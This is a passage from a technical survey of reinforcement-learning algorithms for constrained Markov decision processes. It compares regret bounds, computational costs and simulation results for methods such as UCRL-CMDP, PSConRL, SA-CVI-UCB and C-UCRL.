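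No algorithm can keep both regrets below order √T in every model, so this rate is the best possible up to logarithms. The bound's other factors are larger than those for Chen and colleagues' inefficient algorithm, with S²A in place of S·√A. For a grid with 16 states and 4 actions, S²A is 1,024 and S·√A is 32.

| Algorithm for weakly communicating models | Each regret | Planning | What the learner must know about the environment |
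|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Algorithm 3 | T^(2/3) | Efficient | Span for cost |
| Chen and colleagues, Algorithm 4 | √T | No efficient method known | Both spans |
| Yu and colleagues | T^(2/3) | Efficient | Both spans, margin |
| Yu, Bae and Lee | √T | Efficient | Both spans, margin |

The learner also has to know the rewards, the costs and T. It can use an upper bound on each span and a lower bound on the margin instead of the exact values, but this increases regret. Hong and colleagues point out that without constraints, a rough idea of the diameter is enough to bound the span. Under a cost threshold, the designer has to find a bound another way.

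The constants are large. In the two-state model, both spans are 0.9, but C is about 730, mostly because of a cautious estimate of how much the cost of a block can vary. With the proof's constants and δ = 0.01, the bound on reward regret falls below T only after about 110 billion steps. Yu, Bae and Lee use much smaller bonuses in their simulations.

"Efficient" here means that the running time is polynomial, of order S²A·T^(5/2). The agent plans for about 4T^(3/2) possible totals, which is 4 million for a run of 10,000 steps. In the two-state model, such a run needs about 3.2 × 10¹¹ operations, which take about five minutes at a billion operations per second. At the same speed, a run of a million steps would take about a year.

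The agent can skip much of this work. The total can change by only about H within a block, so the agent needs to plan for only roughly 2T totals around the current one. The million-step run would then take about four and a half hours. If every possible change is a multiple of some unit larger than the current grid spacing, the agent can also use that unit as the spacing without any rounding error. In the two-state model, the total always changes by +0.45 or −0.55, so a spacing of 0.05 is exact.

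The paper covers only one cost. With several, the agent would need a running total for each, and the number of combinations of totals would grow exponentially with the number of costs.

The theorem also assumes that an optimal stationary policy exists, but none exists in the two-room example where crossing has a cost. The proof only requires a comparison policy that loses a bounded amount per block from any starting point and whose values differ little between states. A policy that splits each block between the two rooms meets both conditions, so the same argument gives √T regret in that example.

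### Infinite penalties for exceeding a budget

The idea of tracking past costs in the state is older. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses it for tasks in which the total cost of an episode must stay within a budget in every run, not just on average. It adds the remaining budget to the state and gives the agent an infinite penalty at every step once that budget falls below zero. Any standard learning algorithm can then train on the modified environment. Because the initial budget is just a starting value in the state, a policy trained with one budget can also run with another.

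In practice, Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a finite number n. On a double-pendulum balancing task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, and they used 200 in their other experiments on that task. Such runs became more common again at 10,000 and 100,000, which they attribute to numerical problems. When they removed the remaining budget from the state but kept the penalty, the agent stayed far below the cost limit and performed the task worse.

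An infinite penalty does not suit a limit on a long-run average. In the two-state model, even the optimal policy's running total is above zero about half the time by chance. An infinite penalty on every positive total would therefore rule out that policy. It would also make the differences between state values unbounded, so clipping could not control the effect of model errors. The Huber penalty avoids both problems, but it allows an excess cost of order √T. Sootla and colleagues do not address violations during training.

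### What remains open

Yu, Bae and Lee leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √T regret in weakly communicating models with too many states to list, where the learner has to estimate values from features of states and actions. Their method gives only T^(2/3) regret in this setting, because the values for one total depend on separate estimates for all the totals the agent could reach in the next step.

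A month later, Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, obtained regret and violation of order √K over K episodes for feature-based models with resets, even when rewards and costs change between episodes. Their algorithm uses a multiplier with an extra term that limits its growth, and it does not require a strictly feasible policy. But their result does not cover long-run averages, because their episodes have a fixed length and the blocks in a continuing task have to grow with T.

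## Do the guarantees hold when there are too many states to list?

The √T bounds for average costs so far all grow with the number of states, S, and the algorithms store separate estimates for each state. *Achieving Sub-Linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2023) gives examples where this is impractical, such as a sensor whose battery charge varies continuously and a server with very long queues. A better algorithm alone can't solve the problem, because the lower bound of order √(DSAT) applies to every algorithm. The agent needs to apply what it learns in one state to others. To make this possible, researchers either assume that the environment is linear in known features or give the policy a limited number of adjustable parameters.

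### Environments with known features

In a linear CMDP, each state-action pair has a known list of d numbers, its features φ(s,a). The transition probabilities, reward and cost are all linear in them:

p(s,a,s′) = φ(s,a)·ψ(s′), r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ_r, c(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ_c.

For example, suppose the agent in state 1 of the two-state model can set a dial to any x between 0 and 1, and then moves to state 2 with probability 0.5 + 0.3x. The original actions 0 and 1 are the two ends of the dial. The features can be (1 − x, x, 0) in state 1 and (0, 0, 1) in state 2, so d is 3 however many settings the dial has. Data from one setting also helps the agent predict the effects of the others.

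To plan, the agent needs the expected value V of the next state. In a linear model this is φ(s,a)·w, where w has only d entries. The agent can estimate w by regression, using the features of past steps to predict the values of the states that followed. It never has to estimate ψ, which has d entries for every state. The usual bonus for rarely tried actions becomes

β·√(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ),

where Σ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past steps. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the bonus is β/√(N + 1), which is almost the same as in a finite model. But d then equals S × A, so nothing is gained. The method helps only if a few known features describe the environment exactly, an assumption that *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* calls unrealistic.

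### Three algorithms for linear models

Ghosh and colleagues give three algorithms for linear CMDPs. Their bounds hold with high probability and depend on the environment's size only through its features. The first two require an optimal stationary policy whose average reward and cost are the same from every starting state. The two-room example with a cost for crossing has no such policy, although Ghosh and colleagues say that finite weakly communicating models always have one.

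The first algorithm searches jointly for a policy, its average reward and cost, and the regression weights. Among the combinations that meet the cost threshold and fit the data within a margin of error, it picks the one with the highest average reward. The reward regret and cost regret are each of order √(d³T) times the corresponding span. The agent runs this search only about d·log T times, but there is no known efficient way to do it.

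The search covers only softmax policies, which take action a with probability proportional to exp(φ(s,a)·ζ) for some weights ζ. The proof requires the estimated values of reward and cost to change smoothly with the regression weights, and under a greedy policy they may not. Suppose one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, another has a reward and cost of 0, and the multiplier is 1. Both actions have the same combined value (reward minus the multiplier times cost), so a tiny change in the regression weights can switch a greedy agent from one to the other. The switch changes the cost by 1 but hardly changes the combined value.

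The theorem assumes that the optimal policy is a softmax policy. This is a strong assumption, because softmax policies randomise in every state. With one cost and a unique best occupation measure, the optimal policy randomises in at most one of the states it keeps visiting. Softmax policies can usually only approximate such a policy, though the designer can allow very large weights because the bound depends on the weight limit only through its logarithm.

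The second algorithm is efficient. It plans in blocks of H steps and updates the multiplier only between blocks. The agent must know the margin m of a strictly feasible policy. Comparing each block with the long-run average adds an error of order T/H. The regression errors add H·√(d³T), because the remaining reward in a block can differ between states by as much as H. With the best block length, the regrets are of order (dT)^(3/4). For d = 3 and a million steps, that length is about 14 steps, and both terms are about 72,000. Even in finite models, this improved on the T^(5/6) of the earlier algorithm by Wei, Liu and Ying, which also avoids estimating transition probabilities.

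The third algorithm achieves √T regret efficiently if every policy mixes quickly and explores every feature. It changes the policy in small steps, like Chen and colleagues' algorithm for ergodic models. The exploration condition requires the average of φφᵀ under every policy to have no eigenvalue below some σ > 0. The dial example does not meet this condition, because an agent that always sets x to 0 never observes the second feature. Ghosh and colleagues say that only one known policy needs to meet the condition. The regret bound is proportional to 1/σ, which is at least d if no feature vector is longer than 1.

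### Longer blocks through clipping

Yu and colleagues improved the rate for efficient algorithms from T^(3/4) to T^(2/3) with their moving-multiplier algorithm, PD-LSCVI-UCB (primal-dual least-squares clipped value iteration with upper confidence bound). It clips the planned values, a technique Hong and colleagues had used to get √T regret in linear models without constraints.

The agent clips them at 2ζ above the lowest one, where

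ζ = span for reward + (2/m) × span for cost.

Regression errors are then multiplied by about ζ instead of H, so their effect doesn't grow with block length. With d = 3, a million steps and blocks of 100 steps, H·√(d³T) is about 520,000, while √(d³T) is about 5,200. The moving multiplier still adds √(HT), which limits the block length to T^(1/3) and the rate to T^(2/3).

With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the reward regret is

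Õ((ζ + 2/m)·T^(2/3) + (ζ + 1)·(√(d³T) + d²·T^(1/3))).

The bound on the cost regret is m times the reward bound, plus a term of order √T. The margin matters a lot. In the dial example with a threshold of 0.55, m is 0.05 and both spans are 0.9, so ζ is about 37. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million steps are about 1 million for reward and 50,000 for cost. The reward bound is useless at this run length, because the agent can't lose more than 0.55 per step on average, or 550,000 in total.

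The running time depends on the number of states, S, even though the regret bound does not. To clip the values, the agent must find the lowest value among all states at every step of every plan. The total work is of order d²·S·A·T². With a million states, 10 features, 4 actions and only 10,000 steps, that is about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would take more than a year at a billion operations per second.

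Hong and Tewari avoid this in problems without constraints by taking the minimum only over states the agent has visited, but their proof doesn't work when the multiplier changes. Yu, Bae and Lee need no multiplier, but their rate in linear models is also T^(2/3).

| Algorithm for linear CMDPs | Growth of each regret with T | Efficient? | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, joint search | √T | No efficient method known | The optimal policy is a softmax policy |
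| Ghosh and colleagues, planning in blocks | T^(3/4) | Yes | An optimal stationary policy exists, known margin |
| Ghosh and colleagues, small policy updates | √T | Yes | Fast mixing, exploration of all features, known margin |
| PD-LSCVI-UCB | T^(2/3) | Running time grows with S | An optimal stationary policy exists, known spans and margin |

If the states can't be listed and some policies can stay in one part of the environment, the T^(3/4) algorithm is the only practical choice in the table. It computes values only for states the agent has encountered.

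### Policies with adjustable parameters

Few environments have known features that describe them exactly. Another approach is to pick a function, such as a neural network, that takes a state as input and gives action probabilities as output. The agent then adjusts the function's parameters θ. Actor-critic methods combine such a policy (the actor) with estimates of its values (the critic). Under a cost threshold, they repeat three steps:

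1. Follow the current policy for an epoch, and estimate its average reward and cost. Also estimate each action's advantage, which is how much more valuable the action is than the policy's usual choice in that state.
2. Change θ to increase the average of r − λ(c − τ).
3. Raise the multiplier λ if the average cost was above τ, and lower it if the cost was below. Keep λ between 0 and 2/m.

For the second step, the agent can estimate the gradient by averaging, over the states and actions it encounters,

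advantage of a in s × the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to θ.

In the two-state model with its original two actions, let θ be the logarithm of the odds of taking action 1 in state 1. When θ = 0, the agent takes each action half the time, and its average reward and cost are both 0.565. The gradient of the average reward is 0.028. Many algorithms instead use the natural gradient, which accounts for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. It is the gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher matrix F, which is the average of (∇log π)(∇log π)ᵀ. Here F is 0.109, so the natural gradient is 0.26, which equals the value of action 1 minus the value of action 0.

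With the multiplier included, the natural gradient is 0.26·(1 − λ). λ starts at zero, so the agent first moves towards action 1. The cost is above 0.55, so λ rises, and once it passes 1 the agent moves back towards action 0. The policy and multiplier may circle around the solution for some time, so the theorems bound losses averaged over all epochs.

### From T^(4/5) to √T

Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal gave the first regret bounds for such policies under average cost constraints. In ergodic models, they bound the expected reward regret and the expected realised cost regret by order T^(4/5), apart from an approximation error. Costs build up if the multiplier changes too slowly, but changing it quickly moves the policy's target too much. With a multiplier step size of T^(−2/5) and epoch lengths proportional to T^(2/5), both effects and the error in the gradient contribute T^(−1/5) per step.

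The algorithm requires the mixing and hitting times as inputs. An epoch lasts 16·t_mix·t_hit·T^(2/5)·(log₂ T)² steps, which is about 8.3 million for a million-step run in the two-state model. A run would need nearly 90 million steps to complete one epoch. The method also still depends on the number of states, S. The hitting time is at least S, because some state gets at most a 1/S share of the agent's time.

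Xu and colleagues used natural gradients to reach their rate of 1/√T per step, or √T in total. If the agent doesn't know the mixing time, the rate is 1/T^(0.5−ε), and the run must last at least about t_mix^(2/ε) steps. For a mixing time of 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10²⁰ steps.

*Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs with General Parameterization* (Satheesh and Aggarwal, 2026) extends the √T rate to unichain models, where a policy may leave some states for good. Its algorithm uses much shorter epochs, so the agent can update the policy and multiplier more often.

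The first is a burn-in period. When the policy changes, the agent may be in a state that the new policy will soon leave forever, such as a side room that the agent will no longer enter from the hall. Data from that room would distort the estimates of the new policy's long-run behaviour, so the agent follows the policy for B steps before it uses any data. The probability that it has not reached the policy's recurrent class by then is at most 2^(−B/(2·C_hit)), where C_hit is the longest expected time to get there. If C_hit is 2 and the run lasts a million steps, a burn-in of 160 steps lowers this probability to about one in a trillion. An earlier method for problems without constraints used a burn-in of order √T. With about T/log T epochs, burn-ins of that length would take longer than the whole run.

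The second technique, multi-level Monte Carlo, uses a short run to give the agent an estimate that is as accurate, in expectation, as a long average. The starting state biases a short average. In the slow chain, where the agent leaves either state with probability 0.01 per step, let state 2 cost 1 and state 1 cost nothing. The true average cost is 0.5. If the agent starts in state 1, its expected average cost is only 0.043 over 10 steps, but 0.476 over 1,024 steps.

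To get the second result cheaply, the agent tosses a coin until it comes up heads. If this takes Q tosses and 2^Q is at most 1,024, the agent takes 2^Q steps and computes

g₀ + 2^Q · (g_Q − g_(Q−1)),

where g_j is the average cost over the first 2^j steps. Otherwise, it takes one step and uses g₀. A given Q has probability 1/2^Q, which cancels the factor 2^Q in the expected value. The differences between successive averages then telescope, leaving the expected value of g₁₀, or 0.476. But the agent takes only about 10 steps on average, because long runs are rare.

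The drawback is that single estimates vary widely. With Q = 10, an estimate can reach 512, even though the cost never exceeds 1. These random errors largely cancel over many updates, unlike a bias.

### What the √T bound leaves out

Satheesh and Aggarwal's bound on the expected regrets is

Õ(T·(√ε_bias + √ε_app) + C_tar²·(C_hit + C_tar)·√T).

The first part grows linearly. ε_bias measures how well changes in the policy's parameters can reproduce the advantages of actions. ε_app is half the mean squared error of the best possible critic, for the policy where this error is largest. If that critic's root-mean-square error is 0.1, √ε_app is about 0.07, so the bound allows a loss of about 70,000 per million steps even after unlimited training. An agent that always took action 0 in the two-state model would lose only 50,000. Bai and colleagues' bounds also contain a linear term, from ε_bias. A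 large neural network may make ε_bias small, but Satheesh and Aggarwal's critic is linear in fixed features, so a larger policy network does not reduce ε_app.

The second part depends on the number of states through C_tar, the expected time to reach a state drawn from the policy's long-run distribution, starting within its recurrent class. C_tar is known as Kemeny's constant, and it is at least (n − 1)/2 if the policy keeps visiting n states. With 1,000 such states, the factor in front of √T is at least 125 million, and the bound falls below T only after about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ steps. This dependence remains even when the chain mixes fast. If every step leads to a state picked uniformly at random, the chain mixes in one step, but C_tar is still n − 1.

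The number of parameters also matters. Both Bai and colleagues and Satheesh and Aggarwal assume that every eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is at least some μ > 0. If G is the largest length of the gradient of log π, then μ is at most G²/d for a policy with d parameters. Satheesh and Aggarwal's detailed bound contains the factor G⁶/μ³, which is therefore at least d³, or at least a billion for a network with 1,000 parameters. The assumption also excludes policies that come arbitrarily close to deterministic ones, since the parameters then have almost no effect on the action probabilities, but the best policies under a few cost constraints are mostly deterministic.

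The method doesn't require knowing the mixing time, but the designer still needs an upper bound on C_hit to set the burn-in. The proof also limits the critic's step size, and that limit depends on C_tar.

The cost guarantee is weaker than the reward guarantee because it covers the average costs of the policies used, not the costs the agent incurs. (The theorem in the main text reverses the sign of the cost, but the appendix has it right.) For rewards, Satheesh and Aggarwal bound the difference between what the agent collects and what its policies earn on average by showing that each update changes the policy very little. The same argument should work for costs. Their proof understates how much an update changes a policy's values by leaving out the effect on later actions, but correcting this changes only the constants.

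Satheesh and Aggarwal leave neural critics for future work, and Yu and colleagues cite a March 2026 follow-up by Satheesh and others on the convergence of methods that use neural critics. Weakly communicating models are a harder case for policies with adjustable parameters, because the agent may have to find out which part of the environment is best to stay in. Satheesh and Aggarwal expect this to make gradient estimates unstable.

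## Is sampling a model better than optimism, and what do simulations show?

An optimistic agent has to search through all plausible models before each episode. In posterior sampling, the agent draws one model at random and plans as if it were true, so it only has to solve the ordinary linear program for known dynamics, which is smaller than UCRL-CMDP's by a factor of S.

### Drawing one model at a time

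The agent starts with a prior over transition models. As data comes in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which gives more weight to models that fit the data better. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a model from the posterior, solves its CMDP and follows the resulting policy until the episode ends.

The random draws make the agent explore. In the two-state model, an agent that relied on its estimates gave up on action 1 after reaching state 2 in only two of five tries. Suppose a sampling agent sees the same data and starts with a uniform prior on θ, the chance that action 1 leads to state 2. Each draw from its posterior has a 34% chance of being above 0.5, in which case the agent plans to use action 1 again. The chance of at least one such draw in the next ten episodes is over 98%.

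The analysis relies on a symmetry between the true and sampled models instead of optimism. If the prior correctly describes how environments arise, the two models have the same distribution given the data so far. The best constrained reward in the sampled model therefore equals r* on average, whereas an optimistic agent's planned reward is at least r*. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) uses the same property for tasks with resets and traces it to a 2013 paper by Osband and others. In both methods, the remaining gap is between the agent's planned reward and the reward it receives, and this gap shrinks as data accumulates.

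PSConRL, the algorithm of Provodin and colleagues, ends an episode when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, or when the episode is one step longer than the previous one. The second rule gives the proof a limit on the episode's length that doesn't depend on the model the agent is about to draw. In the two-state model, these rules allow at most about 10,500 episodes in a million steps.

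### When the sampled problem has no solution

UCRL-CMDP can choose a plausible model in which the thresholds are achievable, but a sampling agent must use the model it draws, and sometimes no policy meets the thresholds in that model. In the earlier ergodic version by Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, the agent then ignores the thresholds for that episode and maximises reward. This does no lasting harm if every policy keeps visiting every state, because the agent still collects the data it needs.

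Provodin and colleagues give an example outside the ergodic class where it does cause harm. At every step in state 0, the agent receives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. In state 1 both are zero, and the agent always returns to state 0. (The printed transition probabilities differ, but they contradict the rest of the example.) In state 0 the agent can stay or take an action that leads to state 1 with probability 0.9, which it does not know in advance. The threshold is 0.5275, just above the lowest possible average cost of 1/1.9, or about 0.526.

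A sampled problem has a solution only if the drawn probability is above about 0.896. Under a uniform prior, the first draw exceeds this value 10% of the time. If the agent tries the action once and fails, the chance falls to about 1%. Whenever the draw is too low, an agent that ignores the cost threshold stays in state 0, where it incurs the full cost and learns nothing about the action. In five simulated runs, this agent greatly exceeded the cost threshold and did not learn the true probability.

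Under PSConRL, the agent instead takes the fastest route in the sampled model to the state it has visited least. In the example, this means trying the unknown action. In the simulation, its average cost stayed close to the threshold and it learned the correct probability.

### A theorem that covers too much

For communicating models, Provodin and colleagues state that the Bayesian regret of each component, whether reward or cost, is at most of order D·S·√(AT·log(AT)). The theorem has three conditions:

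- every model that the prior allows has a diameter of at most D;
- some policy meets all the thresholds with a margin m, and under it the agent can get from any state to any other without a fixed cycle;
- T is at least of order (D/m)⁴·S²·A·log²(AT).

The agent doesn't have to know T, the margin or any span. But the last condition requires many steps. In the two-state model with a threshold of 0.55, D/m is 40, so the condition requires about 20 million steps if we ignore constants and logarithms, and about 1.5 × 10¹³ if we include those in the proof.

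The condition is needed because a sampled model may have no policy that meets the thresholds. Once the agent has visited every state-action pair √(T/A) times, the sampled model is usually close enough to the true one that the strictly feasible policy meets the thresholds in both. By the paper's estimate, reaching that point takes at most order D·S·√(AT) steps of exploration. This estimate also has gaps, because the agent heads for a rarely visited state but need not try every action there, and the fastest route in the sampled model may be slow in the true one.

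A more serious problem is that the proof wrongly assumes that the span of the constrained policy's bias function is at most D. Chen and colleagues had found the same mistake in the first proofs by Agarwal and colleagues.

The theorem can't hold for every communicating model. It fails in the two-room example where crossing has a cost, even if the prior puts all its weight on the true model, so that the agent knows the dynamics exactly. Leaving the left room with probability 0.1 and the right room with probability 0.9 gives an average cost of 0.19, well below the threshold of 0.5, so the conditions hold. But the linear program's best solution never crosses, so the agent derives a policy that stays in whichever room it is in. Because it starts in the left room, its reward regret grows by 0.5 per step.

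Excluding models that, like that example, have no optimal stationary policy would not fully solve the problem. When crossing is free, optimal stationary policies exist, but the stay-put solution is still among the best, so the outcome depends on which solution the solver returns. The corrected bound of Agarwal and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers only ergodic models.

### What an average over environments can hide

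Even a correct Bayesian bound allows complete failure in rare environments, and cost constraints worsen this weakness. Without constraints, expected regret is never much below zero, so a low average across environments implies low regret in most of them. If the Bayesian regret is 1,000, environments with an expected regret above 10,000 have a total prior probability of at most about 10%.

Zero Bayesian cost regret does not imply that an agent's cost settles at the threshold, because cost regret can be far below zero in some environments and cancel out violations in others. For example, an agent that exceeds its threshold by 0.05 per step in half of the environments and stays 0.05 below it in the other half has zero Bayesian cost regret.

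The choice of prior also affects whether the theorem applies. In their experiments, Provodin and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior, which acts like a small number of imaginary earlier visits. Almost every model drawn from it is communicating, but their diameters have no upper limit, so the theorem's first condition fails.

In *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017), Agrawal and Jia prove a worst-case guarantee for an algorithm inspired by posterior sampling, in communicating models without constraints. Provodin and colleagues conjecture that their own bounds also hold for fixed environments, because PSConRL did well in three environments not drawn from the prior.

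### Three gridworlds

In these environments, an agent moves through a grid in one of four directions and sometimes slips. It tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, then returns to the start. In the two Marsrover grids, the fast route crosses steep cells. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the fast route leaves the box stuck in a corner. The best policy chooses randomly between the fast route and the safe one.

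| Environment | The agent incurs a cost of 1 when | Threshold | Algorithms compared | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsrover 4×4 | it is in a steep cell | 0.2 | PSConRL, C-UCRL, UCRL-CMDP, Algorithm 3 | 50 for the first two, 10 for the others |
| Marsrover 8×8 | it is in a steep cell | 0.1 | PSConRL, C-UCRL | 30 |
| Box | the box is in a corner | 0.6 | PSConRL, C-UCRL | 30 |

C-UCRL is Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm, and Algorithm 3 is the block-planning method of Chen and colleagues. Provodin and colleagues made all the algorithms estimate rewards, costs and transitions. They also gave C-UCRL a random policy in place of the safe one it relies on, so the version they tested lacks the original's guarantee.

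PSConRL had the lowest reward regret in both Marsrover grids, and its cost regret was similar to C-UCRL's. In Box, C-UCRL settled on the safe route and its reward regret grew almost linearly, while PSConRL found the better mixture fairly quickly. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't include a table of final regrets.

The advantage over UCRL-CMDP probably comes from how soon each agent starts to rely on its data. In a run of a million steps on a grid with 16 states and 4 actions, the margin of error in UCRL-CMDP's confidence set (with b = 2) stays above 1 until the agent has visited a state-action pair 64 times. Until then, the set includes every possible distribution over next states for that pair. The Dirichlet prior in the experiments has a weight of 0.1 for each next state, equivalent to 1.6 visits in total. After ten visits that all led to the same state, the posterior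 gives that state an average probability of 87%.

So the comparison partly reflects how tightly each method describes uncertainty. An optimistic agent with narrower confidence sets would also learn faster, though it might lose its guarantee. Sampling also needs less computation, which is a clearer advantage.

### The radio queue

Singh and colleagues tested UCRL-CMDP on a small version of their radio example. The buffer holds at most 6 packets. At each step, 0, 1, 2 or 3 new packets arrive, with probabilities 0.65, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The radio either stays silent or tries to send one packet, which gets through with probability 0.9. The average queue must not exceed 4.5 packets. Transmitting at every step keeps the average queue at about 0.8 packets, so the task is to save power by letting the queue grow.

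Singh and colleagues compared UCRL-CMDP with Borkar's 2005 actor-critic algorithm, which adjusts state values, the policy and the multiplier at three different speeds. Over 100 runs, UCRL-CMDP kept both regrets low, while the actor-critic's cost regret was very high. The same pattern appeared when they varied the threshold. The actor-critic's lower reward regret, mentioned earlier, came from a further test in which they raised the arrival rate in ten stages, from 0.55 to 1 packet per step. That lower regret may not mean better performance, because a radio can always save power by sending too little.

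Two details weaken this comparison. Borkar's method requires step sizes that add up to infinity, so that the multiplier can always reach the right value. The slowest step size in the experiment, 1/(n·log² n), has a finite sum, so the multiplier may never reach that value. The printed update rules are also inconsistent, because the cost penalty has opposite signs relative to the reward in the value update and the policy update. If the code has the same error, it could explain part of the high cost regret. The experiment shows that UCRL-CMDP can work on a problem with seven states, but it's weak evidence against actor-critic methods in general.

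### Why Algorithm 3 overspends in a chain of eight states

Yu, Bae and Lee tested SA-CVI-UCB, which adds past costs to the state, on a chain of eight states with two actions. In the first six states, one action has a cost of 0 and the other has a cost of 1. The action with cost 1 gives a reward of 0.4 in the first three states, and the zero-cost action gives the same reward in the next three. The agent usually moves one state along the chain, but with a probability of 4% or 6% it jumps to the last state, which gives a reward of 1. The last two states always have a cost of 1 and lead back to the start. The average cost must be at most 0.3.

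This trade-off is deliberate. In the earlier version of the chain by Yu and colleagues, the free action also earned more reward. With the new rewards, an agent that ignores the threshold reaches an average cost of about 0.61. The best policy within the threshold takes the costly action almost only in the third state and earns about 0.257 per step.

Each algorithm ran ten times for 32,000 steps:

| Algorithm | Reward regret | Cost regret |
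|---|---|---|
| SA-CVI-UCB | Sublinear | Sublinear |
| PD-LSCVI-UCB (moving multiplier) | Higher than SA-CVI-UCB | Higher than SA-CVI-UCB |
| Algorithm 3 of Chen and colleagues | Negative | Linear |
| Planning in blocks, by Ghosh and colleagues | Not stated in words | Linear |

The fourth baseline was a random policy.

The linear growth is consistent with Algorithm 3's proven cost regret of order T^(2/3), because Chen and colleagues allow slack in each block equal to the optimal policy's span for cost. In this chain the span is about 0.85, and at 32,000 steps each block lasts 7 steps. The agent can therefore plan for a cost of 2.95 per block instead of 2.1, or 0.42 per step instead of 0.3.

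Yu, Bae and Lee found that the excess was indeed about one span per block, or about 3,900 over 4,571 blocks. The multiplier in this model is about 0.4, so the excess can add at most about 1,500 to the reward, apart from random variation and the effect of the starting state. This extra reward is why the reward regret can be negative.

Within a run, every block adds the same excess, so the cost regret grows linearly. The T^(2/3) rate appears only when we compare runs of different lengths, because the designer uses longer blocks in longer runs:

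| Steps in the run | Steps per block | Excess cost per step from the slack | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 7 | 0.121 | 3,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.042 | 42,000 |
| 32,000,000 | 63 | 0.013 | 430,000 |

The simulation is therefore consistent with the theorem, but at this run length the slack is 40% of the threshold, which is too much for a safety limit.

### How much the bonus matters

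Yu, Bae and Lee also multiplied each algorithm's exploration bonus (or the width of its confidence set) by 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and ran each setting three times. SA-CVI-UCB had sublinear regret in both reward and cost for every factor up to 1. Every baseline had linear regret in reward or cost for at least one factor. Algorithm 3's excess cost was the same for every factor because its slack doesn't depend on the confidence set.

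With a factor of 1, the bonus in the simulation is smaller than the theorem's because the authors left out constants and logarithms and used the penalty's current slope instead of its maximum. For this chain, with δ = 0.01, the theorem's bonus starts at about 13,000 for a state-action pair with one visit, while the simulation's is between 8 and 106. Even a factor of 10 leaves it far below the theorem's value, and the authors report no sublinear regret for factors above 1. The version that did well therefore differs from the one with the guarantee, which would almost certainly learn nothing useful in 32,000 steps.

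The baselines' settings matter as much. The method of Ghosh and colleagues ran with a bonus of 224. A full run visits each state-action pair 2,000 times on average. After that many visits, the bonus still adds 5 to an action's value, although no single reward exceeds 1. The method's cost regret may have grown linearly only because the run was too short for so large a bonus. SA-CVI-UCB and PD-LSCVI-UCB also received exact values for the margin and the spans, computed from the true model.

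### What runs of a single length leave open

None of these tests measures a rate. At 32,000 steps, √T and T^(2/3) differ by a factor of less than 6, which differences in constants can easily hide. Several of the algorithms also set their block lengths from T, so the shape of a curve within one run is weak evidence of the rate, as Algorithm 3 shows. Testing the rates would require runs of many lengths, with the parameters reset for each.

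The environments are also easier than the hardest ones the theory covers. The eight-state chain is ergodic because every policy keeps visiting every state, although Yu, Bae and Lee designed their algorithm for weakly communicating models. In the radio queue, arrivals keep refilling the buffer under any policy. The gridworlds return the agent to the start whenever it reaches the goal. Neither the chain nor the queue includes the case that separates the algorithms in theory, where an agent can settle in one part of the environment and miss another.

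Provodin and colleagues and Yu, Bae and Lee each tested their own new method in environments they chose, against rivals whose settings they also chose. Algorithm 3 is the only learning algorithm that both papers tested, and it met the threshold in the long run in the 4×4 grid but not in the chain. These results need not conflict, because its excess depends on the span and the block length, but they show how much a ranking can depend on the environment. Neither paper compares PSConRL with SA-CVI-UCB, so the simulations don't settle whether sampling beats the best optimistic method.

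## Can the agent stay within its limits while learning, and how safe does that make it?

In the eight-state chain, Algorithm 3 exceeded its limit because every plan allowed more cost than the threshold. An agent can instead plan for less cost than the threshold allows, so that errors made while learning use up this slack before they break the limit. Three algorithms aim for zero cost regret this way. One derives the slack from its data, one fixes it before the run, and one reduces it during the run.

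### Slack from uncertain costs

In C-UCRL, the algorithm of Zheng and Ratliff, the agent knows the transition probabilities but has to learn the reward and the costs. For a state-action pair that it has visited N times by step t, it takes the average cost so far and adds a margin of

√(log(SA(M+1)·π²t³/(3δ)) / (2N)),

where M is the number of costs and π is the number 3.14. It adds the same margin to the average reward and caps both estimates at 1. It then solves the ordinary linear program with these upper estimates. The agent is therefore optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs, whereas a UCRL-CMDP agent is optimistic about both.

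The safety proof relies on no true average cost ever exceeding its upper estimate, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent knows the transitions, so it knows what share of time each policy spends on each state-action pair. When the cost bound holds, a policy that meets the threshold with the upper estimates therefore also meets it with the true costs. If the transitions were unknown, the agent could also misjudge the shares of time, and this argument would fail.

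Pessimism about costs makes it hard to get started. Suppose the agent in the two-state model has to learn the costs, with δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.55. Always taking action 0 has the lowest average cost and splits the time equally between the states. This policy appears to meet the threshold only once the upper cost estimate for state 1 falls to 0.1, which takes about 1,500 visits. Until then the linear program has no solution, so the agent has to follow a baseline policy that the designer already knows is safe. The baseline must also try every action in every state, or the agent might never learn what some actions cost. Taking action 1 in 10% of visits to state 1 would be enough, with an average cost of about 0.515.

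Episode k consists of h steps of the baseline followed by (k − 1)h steps of the newly computed policy. In T steps, the agent completes about √(2T/h) episodes and spends a number of steps of order √T on the baseline. Only these steps guarantee data about every action, so the error per step shrinks as T^(−1/4) and the reward regret is of order T^(3/4). Longer use of the baseline would improve the bound. If episode k lasted about h√k steps, the baseline would take up order T^(2/3) steps, and the same argument would give a reward regret of T^(2/3). (The proof also needs h to exceed a multiple of the baseline's mixing time, but the printed condition has its inequality the wrong way round.)

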